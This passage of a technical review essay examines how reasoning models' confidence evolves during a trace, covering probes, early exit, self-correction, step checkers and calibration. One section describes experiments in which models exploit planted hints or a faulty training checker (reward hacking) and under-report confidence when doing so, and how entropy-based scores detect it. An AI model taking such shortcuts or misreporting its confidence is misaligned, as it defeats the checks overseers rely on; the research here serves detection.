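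On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. To measure the contrast between the benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker in that model.

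Some of the gap on easy questions comes from the monitor's prompt, which instructed it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so its scores start low by design.

An early answer can also change. For a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions and corrected its answer. Stopping the reasoning early, at 90% confidence, could have returned the wrong answer.

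Across many questions, early exit reduced accuracy only slightly. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU-Redux, it saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it saved 50% and also kept 97%. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with "similar accuracy", so the savings depend on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. The system returns the probe's choice among the four options, so this version doesn't work for open-ended questions.

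### Early confidence as a warning sign

Reaching an answer early might be harmless on an easy question, but it might also mean the model wrote its reasoning afterwards to justify the answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces with early confidence contain more flaws. They cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer several times at each point. They defined confidence as the share of these answers that match the answer at the end of the full trace.

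Unlike the mid-reasoning confidence defined earlier, this quantity measures how far the model has settled on its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A steady rise towards 1 is therefore normal and not a sign of miscalibration.

Gai and colleagues then computed the rank correlation ρ between this confidence and the position in the trace. They call a trace prematurely confident if ρ is below 0.4 and progressively confident otherwise. ρ depends on the direction of the trend, not on the level of confidence. A trace that rises from 0.90 to 1.00 in even steps has ρ = 1 and counts as progressive, even though the model had nearly settled on its answer at the start. Classifying the traces with a second measure, which depends on the size of the rise, gave the same label for over 87% of them.

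Another model, o3-mini, checked the traces of two 32-billion-parameter models statement by statement for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions.

| Questions | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, progressive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
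| MuSR (long stories and puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

Premature confidence "strongly predicts" flawed reasoning only on the common-sense questions (CSQA), though the paper's abstract doesn't state that limit. On GPQA and MuSR, the difference is about a tenth. Wrong answers don't explain the CSQA gap, because it also appears among correct answers. With the cutoff at 0.5, 12.5% of the premature traces that reached correct answers had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the progressive ones.

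The flaw counts depend on o3-mini's judgment, which one of the paper's examples gives reason to doubt. A question asks which ideas James might not like. According to the trace, he would probably favor "control model", and the final answer is "manual". The paper presents this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but the question asks what James would dislike, so it makes sense to reject an option he would favor. Using DeepSeek-R1 as the checker gave the same overall pattern, and the two checkers agreed on whether a trace had any flaw for 83.8% of CSQA traces.

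### Training against early confidence

Gai and colleagues also tried to train the habit away, with a method they call progressive confidence shaping. During reinforcement learning, they force answers at six points in each trace. This time, c is the share of forced answers that match the reference answer rather than the model's own final answer. They then subtract a penalty from the training signal for that response:

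penalty = η · (0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀)

The subscripts are percentages of the trace, and η sets the strength. If c rises evenly from 0 to 1, the penalty is −0.7η, which is a bonus. If the model has the right answer throughout, the penalty is 0 because the six weights add up to 0. It is also 0 if the model is never right. So a model that commits early to the right answer mostly just misses out on a bonus, and the penalty is positive only when early correctness outweighs later correctness.

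The largest gain came on a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 19.1% of the puzzles after ordinary training and 61.1% with shaping. The share of its correct solutions with a flaw fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 71.7% to 77.5% on science questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model went from 32.2% to 35.1% on hard mathematics. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, which is only two more problems out of 30.

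Discouraging early confidence explains at most part of the Countdown gain. The method also rewards partial progress, because a wrong response gets a bonus if it comes close to the right answer late in the trace. When Gai and colleagues applied shaping only to correct responses, the gain fell from 42.0 to 24.0 percentage points. Even this version gives extra reward to most correct responses, and that alone could help when correct responses are rare. A useful control would be to give every correct response the same bonus.

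Shaping also made the models somewhat more likely to report what influenced them. When AIME questions came with a misleading hint, the models acknowledged it in the trace in 22.2% of cases, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training.

### Detecting shortcuts

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created situations in which the model could skip the reasoning. In one, the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number. In another, the model learns during training that the question's index number is the answer. In a third, the automatic checker used in training wrongly accepts any number divisible by 5. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes only while the hint or the faulty checker is in place.

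After each reasoning step, their method makes the model begin its answer and looks at the probabilities p of all possible next tokens:

confidence = Σ p · log p

This is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. The method doesn't need the right answer or repeated sampling. The area under the confidence curve gives one score per trace, and a high score suggests a shortcut.

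The test covered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On math questions, the AUROC for telling shortcuts from honest reasoning was 0.78 to 0.83 with the professor's hint, 0.86 to 0.94 with the hidden hint and 0.90 to 0.95 with the faulty checker. On code questions it was 0.64 to 0.77, perhaps because code answers are longer and the first token carries less information about them. GPT-4o, which read the written traces, did worse in every setting on F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

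Asking the models how confident they were didn't work reliably. For one of the models, two ways of asking gave an AUROC below 0.5 in eight of twelve tests, meaning the model tended to report lower confidence when it took a shortcut.

Planted shortcuts are a favorable test for this method. In the first two settings the prompt contains the correct answer, so early confidence is expected. Elsewhere, a model can also be confident early because it knows the subject. Gai and colleagues found more early confidence in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family. The difference appeared before any reinforcement learning and also held among correct answers. Boppana and colleagues saw a similar trend with size and attribute it to larger models storing more knowledge. The timing of confidence alone therefore can't show whether it comes from knowledge, a hint or a bad guess.

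### The failed reproduction

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tried to reproduce the early decoding from *Reasoning Theater* on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe predicted the model's final choice 29.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common option would have been right 26.7% of the time, and with 670 traces the difference could easily be due to chance. At the end of the trace, the probe was right 91.5% of the time.

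Boppana and colleagues had tested the same distilled model on questions from the same set and got a much better result. The table compares those two experiments with the original one on DeepSeek-R1 and a later one by Han and colleagues.

| Experiment | Model | What the probe reads | Success at naming the final option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | Whole trace so far | 88%, average over the trace |
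| Boppana and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Whole trace so far | 64%, average over the trace |
| Han and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Last 64 tokens | 29% a quarter of the way through |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Whole trace so far | 63 points above baseline, average over selected positions |

The weaker probe is a likely cause of the failure, because a probe limited to the last 64 tokens may miss the places where the answer is easiest to read. Han and colleagues also had only 670 traces, while Boppana and colleagues had up to about 4,700 questions to train on. The 64% and the 29% aren't directly comparable, because an average over the whole trace includes the end, where decoding is easy.

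Han and colleagues set the experiment aside because one of its control tests failed, and they don't present the result as a contradiction. Their own experiment on Qwen3-8B supports early decoding, because the probe scored 40 percentage points above the baseline even before the trace had mentioned any option by letter. Early decoding looks real for probes that read the whole trace on multiple-choice knowledge questions, though nobody has matched the original conditions exactly.

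The Qwen3-8B experiment also shows that a probe can predict a model's answer without judging whether it is correct. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

### A decision or the next word?

Han and colleagues' main contribution is a different explanation for why some probes succeed. Just before a model writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe at that position could therefore appear to detect a decision when it is only detecting the next word.

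To separate the two, they used synthetic puzzles in which the model applies a chain of rules to choose among several named candidates. They took the hidden state just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, at a point where it had not yet named the right one. One probe had to predict the next name and another the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, and the second 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. Subtracting the guessing rates gives a gap of

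(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Llama-3.1-8B gave a gap of 0.58.

The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. In the concluding part of the response, the probe predicted the answer correctly 18% of the time sixteen tokens before it appeared, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, the probe's accuracy was back at 39%. Researchers who placed a probe just before the answer could easily mistake this peak for a decision.

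Han and colleagues added a small artificial signal for the right candidate to the hidden states, and the probe detected it. The probe's failure to find an answer therefore wasn't simply due to low sensitivity, but the model might still store its answer in a form this probe can't read.

The order was reversed for Qwen3-8B on ordinary knowledge questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. The task may explain this. A model can answer many knowledge questions from memory, but Llama did no better than chance on the puzzles without written working, so there may be no answer to read early on. This would fit the difference Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions. But the model, probe and positions also differed, and an attempt to vary model and task separately failed because some probes didn't train.

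This objection applies less to the correctness probe of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, because that probe predicts whether an answer is right rather than which answer comes next.

### A readable signal and a used one

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's behavior changes.

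Han and colleagues tried this on the puzzles by replacing the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then wrote the second name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement state came from a random position. So the model uses this information to write the next name, as expected. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. A separate attempt to steer the final answer directly changed none of 400 answers. That attempt was meant to check whether the steering worked at all, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

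Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models contain information about correctness but fail to use it efficiently, because in their early-exit results the model keeps writing after the probe has become confident. But the distilled models learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, whose training did not penalize length. A model trained on such traces may keep checking because it learned that pattern from them, even if the signal affects its reasoning in other ways. For instance, Boppana and colleagues found that traces with high confidence throughout contain fewer than half as many changes of direction per step as other traces (see the next section).

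Forced answering gives somewhat stronger evidence than a probe, because the model itself turns its hidden state into an answer. It shows that the model could answer at that point, but the rest of the trace may still affect the final answer. Gai and colleagues overstate the case when they write that, after an early commitment, the remaining tokens "cannot causally shape the answer". In the Python example, 38 steps of reasoning came before the correction. To show that the later reasoning has no influence, researchers would have to alter it and find that the final answer stays the same.

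## During reasoning: checks on the steps

A probe detects signs of correctness that may never appear in the model's written output. Reasoning models also check their work in writing. They reach a result, write "wait", and go over it again. Researchers have counted how often this rechecking turns a wrong answer into a right one.

### How often reflection changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces per model and numbered the lines. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then listed every line containing a candidate answer, meaning a value that answers the question or needs only one trivial step to do so. If the question asks for the last three digits of N, the line "N = 123456" counts as the candidate 456. A rule-based checker afterwards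 judged whether each candidate was right.

Any reasoning between one candidate answer and the next counts as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or the same wrong answer was repeated. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%.

The 2% is a share of all reflections, including many that follow an answer that is already right and so can't be corrected. Comparing the accuracy of the first and final answers is more informative. The table shows the published figures averaged over the eight models. Its fourth column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

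| Questions | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) | Candidates per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% | 3.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% | 3.4 |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% | 4.6 |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% | 4.8 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% | 5.6 |

Reflection corrects almost none of the wrong first answers on AIME but about two-fifths of those on MATH-500. Part of that difference may come from how answers are checked. AIME answers are whole numbers, while many MATH-500 answers are expressions. If the extractor copies a correct expression in a form the checker rejects, a later restatement in an accepted form looks like a correction. Human annotators found the wrong form in 6% of 426 extracted candidates, often enough to explain some of a 3.8-point gain.

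Kang and colleagues also report that models reflect more on easy problems, which they find counterintuitive. This holds for six of the eight models when reflection is measured by the number of candidates; the exceptions are GPT-OSS-20B and a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But all eight models wrote more tokens of reflection per trace on the harder AIME 2024 than on MATH-500 (3,676 against 2,345 for Qwen3-8B, for instance), so most models re-checked easy problems more often but more briefly.

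### Corrections that the count misses

If a model drops a minus sign in line 3 and restores it in line 5, before it has proposed any answer, the correction counts as part of the first try. There is room for many such corrections, since about three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's trace on AIME 2024 comes before the first candidate answer. The annotators also judged only the candidates that the extractor had found. If it missed an early wrong answer, a later correct one would also be counted as a first try.

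Researchers can also measure the value of reflections by cutting them off. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Average accuracy fell 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had seemed to add. On AIME 2024, however, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although the final answers had been only 0.4 points better than the first ones. Either the detector sometimes stops the model before it has a real answer, or comparing first and final answers understates what the later text contributes.

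Reflections help more as training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, using the same number of training tokens each time. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on traces with six candidates than on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Adding more traces in which a wrong answer gets corrected made no difference. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 4% and 6%, whether such traces made up none or all of the data.

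Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. It improved one 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of its reflections by 0.1.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model that repeats a wrong answer may lack the knowledge to see the mistake, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks, and the statement that the answer is 3 stands at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply without a correction. The measure is

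blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 55.6% of cases when the error is in the user's message, but in only 36.3% when the error is in its own reply. Its blind spot is then 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%.

The errors came from trivial questions, school word problems with planted mistakes, and longer solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, to roughly 7%, without any training. These models could often find the error but didn't start checking for it unprompted.

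Tsui attributes this to training data. In five common fine-tuning sets, the median example contains no correction markers such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170 markers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, although almost none of the traces were about mathematics.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than errors in the user's. The blind spot therefore can't explain why reflections in reasoning models so rarely change the answer.

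The 64.5% also doesn't measure how often models miss errors in ordinary use, because most of the errors weren't their own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they could have caught originally, because either cause could explain why they missed the rest.

It is also uncertain whether authorship is what matters. The model writes a new reply after an error in the user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own reply. Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effect of who made the statement from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

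The benchmark also can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, because every item contains an error and doubt is always the right response.

### Two attempts at a mechanism

Tsui looked for the cause in the hidden states of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. He subtracted the average state in the user version from the average in the model version to get a direction that represents the role. Shifting the hidden state at the end of the error towards the user version made both models correct more of the errors in their own replies, even on questions from a different dataset. The word "Wait" barely moves the hidden state along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

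Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory. They treat an error as a disturbance in the hidden states and multiply together the matrices that describe how each step passes a disturbance on to the next. The spectral radius ρ of the product, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether disturbances eventually grow or die out when the product acts on them repeatedly. According to the theory, a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. A marker such as "Wait" overcomes it exactly when the marker's relative effect on the hidden state is larger than

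κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

These claims are inconsistent. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so every marker should work, and Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous there. They then test "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where, under their theory, there is no blind spot to remove. They also derive in their proof that the effect must be smaller than κ*, but the theorem requires it to be larger.

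No convincing theory yet explains the blind spot, and Petrova and Vejsiu's data on it are doubtful. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, the same figure as Tsui's average over 14, but the rates they give for the individual models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%.

### Confidence and backtracking

Reasoning models write "wait" on their own. Boppana and colleagues found fewer changes of direction in traces where confidence stayed high, but that is only a correlation. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test whether confidence affects backtracking, their word for going back to revise or re-check.

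Three 32-billion-parameter models answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In about 87% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet it proposed an answer about eight times on average. This agrees with Kang's result and extends it beyond mathematics, though it excludes traces that hit the length limit before the model settled on an answer. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the next word was a backtracking word such as "wait" or "but" at least half the time. After the last proposal, this happened in about 2% of cases or fewer.

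The experiment compares two directions in the hidden states:

1. At each proposal, insert a sentence that makes the model rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 9.
2. Average the hidden states with high ratings and those with low ratings. The difference is the confidence direction.
3. Average the hidden states at final proposals and at earlier ones. The difference is the commitment direction.
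4. Add or subtract each direction while the model runs, and measure the change in the stated rating and in the probability that the next word is a backtracking word.

The table shows the distance between the effects of pushing down and pushing up, using the best version of each direction.

| Model | Backtracking probability: confidence direction | Backtracking probability: commitment direction | Stated rating: confidence direction | Stated rating: commitment direction |
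|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changes backtracking about as much as the commitment direction, which was built from examples of stopping and continuing. Cheng and colleagues write that the commitment direction cannot steer stated confidence, but they measured a small effect. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so they aren't the same signal.

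This shows that confidence can influence backtracking, but not that it normally determines whether a model backtracks. Within a trace, the rank correlation between the stated rating and stopping was only 0.22, and the maximum possible was about 0.57. The hidden state's position along the confidence direction correlated with stopping at 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but did not correlate with it in the distilled model. Models sometimes stop out of something like resignation, writing that they have spent enough time and will go with the answer they have.

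Raising confidence from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Waiting 5,000 tokens before raising it recovered most of the lost accuracy, but lost at least half of the reduction in length in two models and nearly half in the third. Cheng and colleagues suggest that overconfidence early in a trace suppresses backtracking at pivotal steps, which would be a kind of correction that Kang's count can't measure. The evidence for this is weak. On the 30 questions of AIME 2026, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% without the delay and only to 79.2% with it, but the distilled model did worse with the delay.

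### When a check raises accuracy

A check helps or harms depending on its error rates and on what the model does after a rejection. Let a be the model's accuracy before the check, f the share of wrong answers that the check passes, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose that after a rejection the model tries once more, independently of the first attempt and with the same accuracy, and keeps the new answer. There are three ways to end up with a right answer:

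- The first answer is right and the check accepts it: a(1 − r)
- The first answer is right, the check rejects it, and the retry is right: a · r · a
- The first answer is wrong, the check rejects it, and the retry is right: (1 − a)(1 − f) · a

Adding these and subtracting the original accuracy a gives

gain = a(1 − a)(1 − f − r)

The gain is positive only if f + r is below 1. A check that rejects a random share q of answers has r = q and f = 1 − q, so its gain is zero, and any check that does better than random helps. The factor a(1 − a) is largest at a = 0.5. It is small when the model is nearly always right, because there are few errors to fix, and when the model is nearly always wrong, because a second attempt will probably fail too. With a = 0.9, f = 0.5 and r = 0.02, the gain is 0.09 × 0.48, or 4.3 percentage points.

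The assumption about retries is generous. Questions that a model got wrong are usually harder for it than average, so a second attempt at them should succeed less often. Let s be the chance that the retry repairs a rejected wrong answer, and t the chance that it returns to a rejected right one. Then

gain = (1 − a)(1 − f)s − a · r(1 − t)

This example uses the same check, with s = 0.1 and t = 0.5. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The check rejects 50 of the wrong answers, and the retries repair 5 of them. It also rejects 18 of the right answers, and the retries turn 9 of those into wrong answers. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6%, although f + r is only 0.52. Accuracy would not fall if the retries repaired at least 18% of the rejected wrong answers, or if the check rejected no more than 1.1% of the right ones.

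In this example, the repair rate, which is the chance that one check turns a wrong answer into a right one, is (1 − f)s = 0.05. That is realistic for some models, since Kang's fine-tuned models had rates of 0.04 to 0.06. The value of t, 0.5, is only an assumption. It is well below the model's accuracy of 0.9, so the rejection itself makes the model less likely to give the right answer. That could happen if the model sees its rejected attempt and responds to the verdict by looking for a different answer.

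Starting over without the rejected attempt is safer. The first formula then applies to each question with that question's own success rate. Differences in difficulty reduce the average gain, but they can't make it negative if f + r is below 1 on every question.

### A theorem about checking each step

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, prove a similar result for checks on single steps. In their simplified setting, a question takes n steps, one accepted wrong step ruins the answer, and the model can retry a rejected step as often as necessary. If a, f and r now describe a single step, the probability that an accepted step is right is

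a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f)

This is higher than a exactly when f + r is below 1, the same condition as for one retry of a whole answer. With a = 0.9, f = 0.5 and r = 0.02, it is 0.946. The improvement compounds over a long solution, so the chance of completing ten steps without an error rises from 35% to 58%.

Unlimited retries have a cost. The expected number of attempts per step in a successful solution is

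1 / (a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f)

which is 1.07 in this example but 2 if the check rejects half of the right steps. With a limited budget, rejecting right steps can therefore do more damage than passing wrong ones. Yu and colleagues also consider retries that get worse after a rejection, because the rejection is a sign that the model is out of its depth. The limit on r then becomes stricter, as in the example where accuracy fell.

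They tested this on very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, which they trained from scratch to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles without natural language. Checking and retrying generally improved accuracy on hard problems in the two larger sizes, but not reliably in the smallest. One of the smallest multiplication models did badly because its check rejected too many correct steps.

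Learning to check also improved some models' answers even when the checks were switched off. This resembles Kang's finding that training on reflections mostly improves a model's first answer.

Some wrong steps only become apparent later, so the researchers also let the model go back to an earlier step after several rejections. This helped in Sudoku, where a bad board visibly breaks the rules, but not in multiplication, where a wrong partial product looks like any other number.

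Reinforcement learning did not make the checks better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. In multiplication, it lowered r and raised f, so the models accepted more steps overall. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the training budget, because false rejections use up attempts and accepting more steps is easy to learn. A similar shift in large models might help explain why their reflections mostly confirm what they have already written, but the result comes from tiny models on two tasks.

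### Outside checkers that interrupt

A program that does the checking can't drift in this way, because training the model doesn't change it. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, let a computer algebra system read a model's solution while the model writes it. The system works in four stages:

1. A text filter finds each completed equation and splits chains such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.
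2. The filter skips definitions, trivial statements, and equations whose two sides contain different symbols. The last rule excludes many equations that the model wants to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which isn't supposed to hold for every x.
3. The algebra system puts numbers in for the symbols and compares the two sides. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the model keeps writing in the meantime.
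4. If the sides differ, the system deletes whatever the model has written after the faulty line. It adds a sentence beginning with "Wait" that tells the model the line is wrong and what values the two sides have, and the model continues from there. It does this at most three times per question.

The checker can test local identities, where one expression should equal another whatever the context, so it catches wrong signs and incorrect expansions. It misses misread questions, unsuitable methods, correct calculations from false premises, and errors that the model makes in prose.

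The test used 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, each run five times. An answer counted as flagged if the checker found a false equation in it. For runs without interruptions, the researchers applied the same rule after the model had finished.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
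| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The answers were only 6% to 7% longer, and accuracy among unflagged answers hardly changed. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems it had solved in one, two or three of four other runs. The factor a(1 − a) predicts this pattern.

The checker found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, but it also flagged many right ones. Without interruptions, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but more than half of its answers had a flag. Even if the checker flagged 72% of the wrong answers, about a quarter of all answers were flagged but right. Some of these flags are probably false alarms, since the checker doesn't account for any assumptions in the question, and others may mark slips that the model later corrected. In the second formula,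 r is high here, and the check helps only because the model usually gets back to the right answer after an interruption.

Elimelech and colleagues compare their method only with uninterrupted writing, but Tsui's result suggests that the word "Wait" alone could account for some of the gain. Interrupting the model with the same wording at randomly chosen correct equations would show how much the checker itself contributes.

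### Where the error began

The line that fails a check may not be the line with the original error. Suppose a question asks for the area between two circles with the same center and radii x and y. The right formula is π(x² − y²), but in line 2 the model writes A = π(x − y)². The algebra checker skips this line because it looks like a definition. In line 7, the model writes π(x − y)² = π(x² − y²), which is false, and the checker interrupts. If the model then redoes line 7 correctly, it gets π(x² − 2xy + y²), which is the wrong area. The error in line 7 had canceled the one in line 2, so correcting only line 7 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

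In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish where an error arises from where it becomes visible. For each block of a trace, they check whether the earlier text supports it and whether it supports the next block. An ordinary step-by-step checker does only the first check and treats the first block that fails as the source of the error.

They prove that asking both questions never finds the first sign of trouble later than asking only the first question, and sometimes finds it earlier. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a second test can only add places to flag. They also prove that answers to the first question alone can't always identify the earlier place. Two traces can get identical verdicts from a checker that looks only backwards, yet differ in where a block stops supporting the next one.

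When a block fails only the second test, the fault may lie in that block or in the next one. Wang and colleagues' method splits the two blocks into smaller steps and checks them again. If the conflict remains, a language model reads the whole trace and proposes likely origins of the conflict, and the method compares these candidates, partly by rewriting them.

This is hard to combine with real-time interruption, because the second test has to wait for the next block and the search for an origin uses the full trace. Going back to the origin would also mean deleting more text. Elimelech's system deletes only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer on average, and it leaves the faulty line in place so that the model can refer to it. In the circles example, the system would have to go back to line 2 and delete everything after it.

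## How the length of reasoning changes confidence, and when to stop

Developers can make a model reason for longer or stop it early. Experimental results conflict on whether more reasoning makes the model's stated confidence more trustworthy, partly because the experiments differ in how they vary the length and which scores they use.

### Forcing a longer trace

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, controlled the length of the reasoning trace. They gave 270 questions, about half on facts and half on mathematics, to a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each run had a fixed reasoning budget, from zero to about 3,500 tokens. If the model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, they cut off the trace and asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer.

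With no reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With a budget of a few hundred tokens, the AUROC reached 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On the fact questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, which makes them a cleaner test of how reasoning affects confidence.

The confidence was still much too high. It averaged about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, so with 63% of answers right the overall mean was

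0.63 × 95% + 0.37 × 80% ≈ 89%

Mean confidence was 26 points above accuracy, so the ECE was at least about 0.26. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in that gap but not in ECE. The improvement that Podolak and Verma call better calibration is better discrimination.

They argue that the model has no internal sense of its own uncertainty to report, and that it has to write out alternative answers first. To test this, they gave the model's reasoning traces to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and predicted which one the model would choose. The more evenly GPT-4o-mini's prediction was spread over the candidates, the higher the uncertainty. For traces of 3,400 tokens, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the model's own stated confidence.

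The two scores rank answers about equally well, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they aren't the same signal. The prompt also told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the published example contains the sentence "I'm pretty confident about that." The reader could have relied on such remarks instead of inferring uncertainty from the alternatives. The question-only probes described earlier found a signal of success before the model had written anything, so a poor stated confidence at zero tokens shows that the model doesn't report such a signal, though it may still have one.

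*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The paired models differ in more than the length of their reasoning traces, so this alone doesn't show that length is the cause. But calibration also improved as a trace went on, and it got worse when the researchers removed the passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked.

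### Raising the reasoning effort

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The results were mixed, although the abstract reports that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Calibration improved on average across the datasets. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose a little, but ECE rose much more and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

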